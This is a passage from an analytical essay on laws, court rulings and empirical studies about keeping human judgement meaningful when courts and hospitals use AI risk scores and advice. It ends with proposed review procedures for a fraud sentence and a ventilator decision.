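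Researchers could separate these explanations by telling participants how many of the tool's errors the judge had corrected. Two groups would learn that 50 of the tool's last 1,000 recommendations were wrong, but the first would be told that the judge corrected 40 of them and the second that she corrected none. If both groups thought the procedure equally fair, they would evidently value her authority for its own sake. If the second group thought it no fairer than a robot court, courts with ineffective review could keep the public's approval only as long as the public didn't know how few errors the judges corrected.

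## Laws and court rulings that reserve the decision to a human

Several legislatures and high courts now require a human to make these decisions, but they differ widely in what they demand of that person. Some rules require only that a human take part. Others require someone with the authority to reject the AI's advice, or with the training to understand it. The strictest rules require an independent judgement, and these are the hardest to enforce because nobody else can observe how a judge or doctor reached a decision.

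### Three versions of a Virginia law

In January 2025, Virginia delegate Cliff Hayes introduced a bill on AI tools in criminal justice. According to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025), he wanted to prevent over-reliance on the tools and keep human judgement central to decisions about people's liberty.

The original text of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) would have required a "qualified human decision maker" to review and approve an AI tool's recommendation before it could inform a decision about release, sentencing, probation or parole. It would also have required documentation of the recommendation and the reviewer's reasons for accepting, modifying or rejecting it.

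The version legislators first passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *HB 1642* (2025), dropped the documentation requirement and barred only decisions made "solely on the basis of" a tool's recommendation. The governor returned the bill with amendments, which the legislature accepted unanimously, according to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025). The law took effect on 1 July 2025. Its final text, in the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), leaves the decision to the judicial officer and forbids any decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

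| Version | What it required | Could the judge sign after seeing only the ticked box? |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | A qualified person reviews the advice and records reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it | Only if someone had recorded a reason |
| As first passed | The judge decides, and not solely on the tool's recommendation | No, but a breach would be hard to prove |
| As enacted | The judge decides, and a human is involved | Probably |

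The enacted version would govern the case of the woman convicted of fraud if it covers the worksheet. The law applies to "any machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and generates recommendations. A points worksheet is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but a court might read "machine-based" as modifying both "system" and "algorithm" and exclude a worksheet that a probation officer adds up by hand.

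If the law does cover it, a judge with forty cases could still see the tick and order probation without opening the file. A judicial officer would have made the decision, and a human would have been involved. A lawyer could object that a judge who merely copies a recommendation has not "made" a decision, as *Justice by Algorithm* argues about Judge Joe. But the law gives no test for telling copying from deciding, and it does not require judges to give reasons, which would help a court apply one. It also creates no new ground of appeal, since it allows only challenges that other law already permits.

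The law would still prohibit some arrangements. If probation took effect after seven days unless the judge blocked it, and she let the time run out, it would be hard to claim she had made the decision.

### Loomis and the duty to give reasons

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's ruling in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) requires the state's judges to do more than this. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing contained COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk on all three of the tool's scales. The report also included a warning that such scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's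 history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

Loomis argued that the scores had denied him due process because the maker's trade secrets kept him from testing their accuracy, they were based on the behaviour of a group, and they took account of his sex. The court disagreed. It said he could check the 21 answers about his history listed in the report, though not how the program weighed them. It held that a score could help a judge to reach an individual sentence if other factors supported it, and that taking account of sex made the scores more accurate.

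The court nevertheless set limits. A judge may not use the scores to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The scores also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and any report that includes COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

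- the maker has kept secret how the program weighs factors and calculates risk;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring as populations change;
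- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

This ruling would allow something like Virginia's worksheet, because the court lists diverting low-risk offenders from prison among the permitted uses. That is hard to reconcile with the ban on using scores to determine who goes to prison. The court says a score can be relevant without settling the matter. But if a low score helps some offenders avoid prison, not having one counts against others, as it did when Virginia judges treated a blank box as advice against leniency. In *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly told ProPublica that, whatever the warnings, a high score will make a person much less likely to avoid incarceration, other things being equal.

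A judge who simply deferred to a COMPAS score could usually still meet the duty to give independent reasons by finding support for the score in the file afterwards. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so a judge who cites the score and then the offender's history may be citing much of the same evidence twice.

The judge who sentenced Loomis had not seen the full list of warnings. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because the judge said at a later hearing that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. He may have been right, since the report recorded 12 previous arrests, but nobody can observe what he would have decided without the scores. The Dane County researchers faced the same problem, so they had to randomise whether the judge in their study saw the advice.

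Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack held that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, a distinction that only the judge can verify. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to evaluate the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, so that an appeal court could check their reasoning. She also wrote that her own court understood little about COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers, yet they had refused a brief from the company that made it.

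### Deciding before asking ChatGPT

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court looked for evidence that a judge, rather than an AI system, had decided a health care dispute. A mother had asked her autistic son's health insurer to waive charges and pay for his transport to treatment. A court ruled for the boy, and in January 2023 a second judge confirmed the ruling in a judgment that included answers from ChatGPT 3.5.

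The court concluded that the judge had decided the case before consulting ChatGPT. The judgment set out a position, the constitutional rules and a precedent, and then resolved the dispute. The judge put questions to ChatGPT and copied out the answers only afterward. The court therefore held that the decision was valid, although the judge had not fully met its standards of transparency and responsibility. It told judicial staff to follow twelve principles, including human control, verification and "no sustitución de la racionalidad humana" (not replacing human reason). It also ordered the judiciary's governing council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, to publish guidance. The next month, the council sent the ruling to court staff throughout the country in its *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

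This test comes closer to requiring independent judgement than anything in Virginia's law, because a judge who decides before consulting a machine reaches the decision without it. But the court inferred the order of events from the layout of the written judgment, and a judge could adopt ChatGPT's view and then write a judgment that discusses the law first. Deciding first also gives limited protection if the judge can revise the decision after seeing the advice. Some of the physicians who diagnosed rare blood diseases gave up better answers that they had already written down.

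Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, discusses the ruling in connection with the right to a "natural judge", the judge whom the law has appointed to hear the case. A narrow reading of this right, like a narrow reading of the argument from state authority, would require only that judge's signature, but the Colombian court also examined how the judge had reached the decision.

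### China's permanent ban

China has the most emphatic rule. Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields* (2022) forbids AI to decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. Judges may use the output only as a reference, they bear responsibility for the decision, and they may decline to use the software or stop using it at any time. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

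Other parts of the document may make it harder for judges to use this freedom. Article 5 lets courts use AI output as a reference in supervising judges, and Article 10 supports software that warns when a judgment deviates from the norm. Such warnings could expose a corrupt or careless sentence. But a judge who expects to have to explain only her unusual sentences has a reason to stay close to the average, even though she has full authority to depart from it.

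The document is guidance, and the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government notes that China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings. Newer software may also weaken the rule even when courts comply with it. In May 2026 a Shenzhen court and several research institutions published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), a guide to AI agents, which are programs that can plan a task and carry out the steps themselves. The guide warns that agents could hollow out judges' core powers. An agent might choose which evidence to summarise and which precedents to cite, and so largely settle the direction of a judgment before the judge signs it.

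### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A separate 2016 directive covers criminal courts. Its Article 11 contains a similar ban but lets national law authorise automated decisions with safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

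The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants couldn't get an explanation from either company, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have made no decision to explain.

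This test depends on what people do with a score, not just on who can reject it. Suppose the man of seventy is on a ventilator in a European hospital whose doctors withdraw life support almost every time the model recommends it. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the model's output might itself count as the decision, even though a physician signs each order. A court would have to extend the ruling from loans to medicine, and the daughter's part in the decision would complicate the comparison.

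Nominal review could still pass the test. If other teams at the hospital often reject the model's advice, the overall record will look acceptable even if this man's physicians never questioned the four per cent. A hospital whose doctors check every case carefully could also fail it, since a high rate of agreement does not prove deference.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Recital 61 of the EU's 2024 AI Act allows AI to support judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law but do not impose duties. The binding part is Annex III, which classes as high-risk any system that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. This would include software that drafts a criminal sentence. The annex separately covers some tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk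 of reoffending.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of possible "automation bias". Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

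This requires much more than a human's presence, but it covers only what the overseer is able to do. A physician could take a course on automation bias, work with a clear display and an easy way to reject the advice, and then spend ten seconds before accepting the recommendation to withdraw the ventilator. The maker and the hospital might both have complied, unless a court decided that "support" includes enough time. Making physicians aware of automation bias may also do little, since training in AI did not protect those in the Pakistan trial from planted errors.

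None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the systems in Annex III, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as many medical devices.

### Insurers and the bedside

Some American laws on health insurance specify more exactly what the human must do. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A doctor could hardly do all that in 1.2 seconds, the time ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent on a claim, but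 one who skimmed the file for a minute and then followed the software might well meet the requirement.

Other states have chosen different wording. Nebraska forbids using an AI-based algorithm as the sole basis for a denial, while Texas bars automated systems from making a denial even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in 2026, comes closest to explicitly requiring independent judgement. An insurer's medical director must personally review a denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. An investigator would still need evidence of how the director worked, such as the records of performance targets and discipline that the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over.

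California and Texas require a human only for unfavourable decisions, so an insurer's software may approve care on its own. A state could likewise divert offenders with low scores automatically and let only a judge send someone to prison. The woman convicted of fraud would then get probation whether or not a busy judge noticed the tick. But sentencing differs from insurance because victims and the public also have a stake in a lenient sentence, and the judge might know of a new fraud that the score missed.

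The ordinary law of consent, rather than these insurance laws, governs who may withdraw the ventilator, and in most American states it leaves that decision to the daughter. She may have this authority without anyone having explained to her where the four per cent came from. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, says that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. This principle covers medicine in general, so hospitals have to work out what it means for a clinical ethics consultation.

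### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran one of the 2019 experiments on predicting reoffending, thinks many such rules rest on a mistake. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. It also found that, by making oversight look reliable, the policies help governments justify using faulty tools and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. This is close to what Chen and colleagues call human-washing. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), Green adds a practical reason why people fail at oversight, which is that they often have many cases and little time.

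Loomis illustrates the second problem. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that it could not evaluate the scientific reliability of the research on COMPAS, and that the state had not completed its own validation study. It allowed the tool anyway, and relied on warnings to help trial judges give the scores their proper weight. Those judges had less time than the Supreme Court and no better access to the program. The warnings described what was unknown about COMPAS, which gave judges little basis for deciding how far to discount a particular score.

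Green would replace this reliance on individual overseers with review by institutions. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review both the justification and the evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Under this proposal, Virginia would have had to examine how judges respond to a blank box before giving its worksheet to every court in the state.

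A defender of human oversight can answer that Green's first claim is too general. The bail studies in Dane County and by Angelova and colleagues had uneven results, but they show that oversight sometimes works. The better reply is that finding the tool's errors is only one reason to have a judge. An offender may also be owed reasons from somebody who has considered her case, and nobody at a public review of the worksheet years earlier could have known about the man who threatened her brother. A state could use Green's institutional review to decide whether a tool is fit for use and still keep the judge who hears that story.

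The reply works better for some laws than for others. The AI Act combines human oversight with duties to manage risks and test accuracy, so it doesn't depend on the overseer alone. Virginia's law doesn't require the tool to be tested or the judge to give reasons. The state therefore still complies if a judge signs without reading the file, even though the offender gets neither a check on the score nor a person's considered judgement.

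## Ways to make human review effective

A statute can require a judge to make the decision, but her chance of catching a mistaken score depends on when she sees the score, what explanation comes with it, how long she has, and whether anyone checks her work. Most statutes leave these details open. At least seven procedures address them, but researchers have tested these procedures mainly on clinicians and members of the public, and hardly at all on judges. Some also require a known right answer, which an ethics consultation rarely has.

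| Procedure | Who took part in the main tests | Does it suit ethics consultation? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the advice | Physicians, veterinary radiologists, the public | Yes |
| Pause or reason before accepting it | The public | Yes |
| Have the system explain itself | Physicians | With care, since nobody can check a moral conclusion against an answer |
| Give written reasons | Little direct evidence | Yes |
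| Refer uncertain cases to a human | Radiologists in routine screening | Only for medical predictions |
| Give human and machine separate tasks | Little direct evidence | Partly, since software can search for facts |
| Plant errors, limit workloads, audit overrides | Little direct evidence as routine checks | Workload limits do, but planted errors must concern facts |

### Deciding before seeing the advice

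Prison officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. They see the tool's rating, then confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, report that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2 per cent of the time, although 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates high-risk go on to reoffend. Officials who start from the tool's rating may never form an opinion of their own. If they have to record one before seeing the rating, they have something to compare it with.

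Agudo and colleagues tested whether people judge more accurately if they make their own judgment before seeing an AI system's. In the study, 150 members of the public in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system gave the right rating in two cases and a wrong one, which contradicted the witnesses, in the last. In that last case, 66.2 per cent of the people who judged first were right before they saw the system's rating, but only 43.2 per cent were right afterwards. Among people who saw the system's rating from the start, 34.2 per cent were right. The difference between 43.2 and 34.2 per cent could be due to chance.

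Only 25 of the 150 adopted the wrong rating outright. Another 67 chose "medium", apparently compromising between the witnesses and the machine. A judge who did this with a mistaken score would pass the wrong sentence, but an auditor who counted how often judges agreed with the score would record her as independent.

Professionals may instead rely too little on AI. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag at once reported that finding 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who had recorded their own view first. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, those who recorded a view first were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 against 62 per cent) and slightly less accurate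 when it was right (94 against 96). After seeing the AI's results, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5 per cent of the ones that conflicted with the AI, even though it was more accurate than they were.

Whether the AI or the physician assessed the case first made little difference to overall scores in a trial with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found average scores of 85 per cent when the AI went first, 82 per cent when the physician did, and 75 per cent when physicians used only conventional resources. The difference between 85 and 82 could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's answer first did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This result might not hold for a less accurate AI, because seeing advice early is useful when the advice is good.

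In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently, but its output seems to have leaned towards what the physicians had written, so its agreement can't count as a second opinion. A hospital can prevent this by keeping the physician's answer out of the software until the software has produced its own.

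Reviewers often take longer when they form an opinion before seeing the AI's advice. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that in several studies radiologists read faster, with minimally poorer performance, when they saw the computer's marks from the start. The veterinary radiologists, however, spent about three minutes on each image in either order. Apart from any effect on accuracy, recording the first opinion lets a court or hospital see what the advice changed. An ethics committee could keep such a record without knowing which opinion was right.

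### Making the user stop and think

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and planned pauses to interrupt quick, habitual judgements. Designers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, applied them to AI advice. Members of the public chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal, with suggestions from an AI. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to load, or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still followed some.

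People disliked the designs that helped them most, and the benefit went disproportionately to participants who enjoy effortful thinking. A court therefore can't assume the procedure would help a tired judge who dislikes the extra screen. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase people's mental load and worsen their performance.

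A 30-second delay in each of forty cases would add 20 minutes to a judge's morning, but it might not make her think about the cases. A question such as "What in this file might make the score misleading?" would help her more. An ethics consultant could ask a patient's daughter what her father would have disliked about a recommendation. Neither question requires a right answer, but people can learn to answer both with a stock phrase.

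### Explaining the advice

An explanation should help a reviewer find the mistake in bad advice, but it can also make bad advice more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for GPT-4's advice in an experiment where 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some radiologists received no advice. The others received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

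| Format | Accuracy of the model's first choice | Radiologists' gain over no advice | How often they followed a wrong first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge when the model is wrong. The table only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning gave no significant advantage.

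The radiologists may not have examined the reasoning closely. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91 per cent of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94 per cent if it was faulty. Some of them probably already knew the diagnosis and did not need to check the reasoning.

The ranked list is the clearest warning that a fuller answer can increase trust in wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes a physician less likely to think of a sixth. But the list may not have caused the whole difference, because the advice was wrong on different cases in each format and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided. The assistant in the Madrid trial also gave brief reasons for its suggestions, and physicians who saw wrong suggestions still seemed to move towards them. Cusacovich and colleagues report that consultations with the assistant took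 10.7 per cent longer.

Explanations take time to read. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, so forty of them would give a judge about 7,500 words to read in a morning. A persuasive explanation is riskier in ethics because no test result will expose a bad conclusion. It would be more useful for the explanation to list the facts behind the recommendation so that the daughter could correct them. She might know, for example, that her father was joking about his pacemaker when he spoke of "never being kept alive by machines".

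### Written reasons

Requiring a reviewer to write down her reasons at least makes her find some. But the rule can backfire if it applies only when she rejects the advice. Suppose a statement of reasons takes ten minutes, and a judge would like to depart from the score in ten of her forty cases. Doing so would take 100 minutes of writing, and she saves ten minutes each time she follows the score despite her doubts. She will therefore tend to depart from it only when the better sentence seems worth the extra work.

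If the reviewer has to give reasons in every case, agreeing with the advice saves her no time. However, writing forty statements would take nearly seven hours. The rule could instead require her to explain one case in five, chosen at random after she has decided, whether or not she followed the advice. This would take 80 minutes, and agreeing would still take as much effort as disagreeing.

There is little direct evidence on whether requiring reasons improves decisions in courts or clinics. Virginia judges must give reasons for departing from the guidelines, and their closer adherence to them hints that such rules raise compliance. If a legislature thought needless imprisonment was the worse mistake, it might also want an unequal burden, with reasons required for every prison sentence, whatever the tool recommended.

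A judge who writes her reasons after seeing an AI's score may only be defending its advice. If she writes them before she sees the score, they can't be a justification for following it. Members of an ethics committee can also write their reasons before seeing the AI's advice, because they can explain their views even when no one knows which view is correct.

### Referring uncertain cases

Referring only uncertain cases to a person saves reviewers' time but misses the system's confident mistakes. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 offenders and refers the 100 it is least certain about to a judge. If the tool is wrong about 30 of those and 27 of the other 900, even a flawless judge would leave 27 of the 57 errors in place, because the judge never sees those cases.

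If the tool's output takes effect in the other 900 cases, a human no longer makes the final decision in them. The court can avoid this by having the judge decide every case and having the tool withhold its recommendation when its confidence is low. But the tentative Madrid finding on hard cases suggests that the judge might then get no help where she needs it most.

Breast screening gives some idea of how professionals respond to such sorting. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software that labelled some scans as normal before radiologists opened them. Some radiologists read all the "normal" scans in a row with the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. They had practical reasons, such as sharing notes more easily with colleagues who used the other software, but the label still affected how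 they would read a scan before they had looked at it.

Sorting cases also changes what reviewers see as ordinary. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that a radiologist given a list with an unusually high share of cancers may unconsciously change her threshold for calling something suspicious. A judge who saw only difficult fraud cases might likewise lose her sense of a typical one.

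In clinical ethics, a model can estimate its uncertainty about whether the man on the ventilator will survive, but it has no comparable way to measure how uncertain it should be about whether a small chance of survival justifies more treatment. Starke and colleagues' scope boundary fits better here because it marks missing knowledge about the patient without putting a number on it.

### Separate tasks

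Humans and software can also stop sharing tasks, since people supervise software badly when they check work they couldn't do well themselves or watch for rare errors while doing something else. A court could divide its work into smaller tasks and give some of them entirely to software, such as transcribing hearings, sorting documents and removing names from published judgments. Judges would keep the tasks that need a judge. If the two contributions to a task couldn't be separated, as when software drafts a judgment and a judge edits it, the court would have to assign the whole task to either the judge or the software, even if that meant banning the software.

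This proposal avoids the pretence of supervision, but it is hard to decide which tasks are clerical. A summary of a file that leaves out the threats against the woman's brother could change her sentence, even though summarising looks like clerical work. A transcript is safer because people in the courtroom can correct it as it appears. It therefore makes sense to ask of each task whether somebody would notice the machine's mistake without repeating its work.

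When humans and the machine do separate tasks, there is also no one who routinely catches the machine's errors, so the tool needs stronger testing before anyone uses it. Most judges lack the skills and time for this testing. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, concludes that overseeing high-risk decision support under the EU's AI Act is too big a task for the judges who use it to handle alone, and proposes a different way to involve them.

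In sentencing, a natural division is for the tool to estimate the risk of reoffending and the judge to decide what the crime deserves. The two tasks can't be separated completely, because the sentence has to combine them. In a hospital, software could search years of records for anything the patient had said about life support, and people could decide what those remarks meant. A person should search the records as well, even though this is less efficient, because missing a letter about the patient's wishes could be fatal.

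### Checking the reviewers

A court could test its judges by planting errors in the advice they receive. It should use closed cases, since a false score in a live case might affect a real sentence. The test needs many cases to be informative. If a judge catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 27 to 73 per cent. At 20 minutes per file, even this estimate would take nearly seven hours of her time, so a court would do better to pool results from many judges.

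Judges may also be more careful when they know that a file is a test. The method only works if everyone would recognise the planted mistake, such as another person's conviction in the offender's record. An ethics committee could be tested with a wrong diagnosis, but not with a "wrong" view about the value of the patient's life.

Courts can limit judges' workloads without knowing the right decision in each case, but doing so is expensive. A judge with 40 cases in a three-hour morning has four and a half minutes for each. At 20 minutes each, the judge could hear only nine. The mix of cases matters too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which judges with limited capacity respond less to a tool's recommendations as "high risk" predictions become more common. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that courts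 shouldn't assume a procedure tested with few "high risk" predictions will work with many.

Auditors should examine the reasons for overrides as well as their number. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful information that a tool lacks, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, such as the judge's tiredness. Judges are unlikely to record tiredness as a reason for rejecting a score, but auditors can check whether a judge's overrides cluster at the end of the day. Auditors should also examine decisions made by people other than the judge. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites fieldwork by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where tools tended to move discretion to less visible places. In Virginia, for example, an official might decide how to record an old offence or whether to fill in the worksheet.

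### A procedure for the fraud sentence

Lawyers in Virginia often agree on a sentence before the judge sees the case, so a procedure that covers only the judge would start too late.

1. A probation officer completes the worksheet, and both lawyers check its facts. The court keeps the resulting score sealed, even during plea negotiations.
2. The judge reads the file and asks the woman the same open questions that she asks every defendant, including why the offence happened. This gives the woman a chance to mention the threats against her brother.
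3. Before seeing the score or any sentence the lawyers have agreed, the judge records the heaviest sentence the fraud deserves, the sentence she would pass now, and her main reason.
4. The court unseals the score, together with the facts behind it and the share of similar offenders who were convicted again. If the woman misses the cut-off, the form states that this is not a recommendation for prison.
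5. The judge considers any agreement between the lawyers and passes sentence, without exceeding the limit she recorded. She writes one sentence on what the score changed, whether or not she followed it.
6. The sentencing commission limits the number of cases per morning and withholds the score in a random tenth of them, to learn what difference it makes.

If the judge first recorded three months in jail, a low score might persuade her to order probation instead, but a high score could not take her above the limit. This rule suits a worksheet meant to divert people from prison, but a legislature that wanted longer terms for dangerous offenders would reject it. The procedure would also take far more work than glancing at a ticked box.

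The judge's review would look like a formality if she gave the same reason for many different offenders, or entered her provisional sentence without opening the file. The commission could also give her closed files in which some of the scores came from another person's criminal record. If she moved her sentences as far towards those scores as towards correct ones, her review would offer offenders little protection from that kind of mistake.

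### A procedure for the ventilator

The team treating the 70-year-old man has to separate the medical question from the moral one, and listen to his daughter before a prediction can influence what she remembers.

1. Each physician writes down an estimate of his chance of survival, and of his chance of recovering his mind, before opening the model's output. Nobody enters these estimates into the software.
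2. The model gives its survival estimate with a margin of error and a description of the patients behind it. It makes no recommendation to withdraw treatment, and its display notes that it has no information about what he wanted.
3. A member of staff from outside the team searches his records for written instructions. Software may search them too.
4. An ethics consultant asks the daughter how her father spoke about illness and dependence, writes down her answers and reads them back to her. Only then may she choose whether to see a preference prediction, if the hospital has one.
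5. The physicians explain the options, including another week of ventilation with a fixed date to reconsider. If they disagree about whether his life would be worth prolonging, they tell her so.
6. The daughter decides, and the consultant records her reasons in her own words, whether she continues treatment or stops it. Silence never leads to withdrawal.

Where the law gives the decision to a physician, he would take the last step and record how he had used the daughter's account. The procedure takes several hours of staff time and may keep the man on a ventilator for days he would not have wanted. The fixed date limits that harm. Continuing treatment is also a decision, and it shouldn't be made merely because everyone finds it easier to wait.

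The hospital can't audit this decision by checking whether it was right, but it can check whether the physicians recorded their estimates before opening the model's output and whether the consultant's notes contain anything specific to this patient. Some weeks later, if the daughter is willing, someone from outside the team could ask her what the alternatives were and who made the choice. If she says the doctors had already decided and she only signed the form, her part in the decision was nominal.
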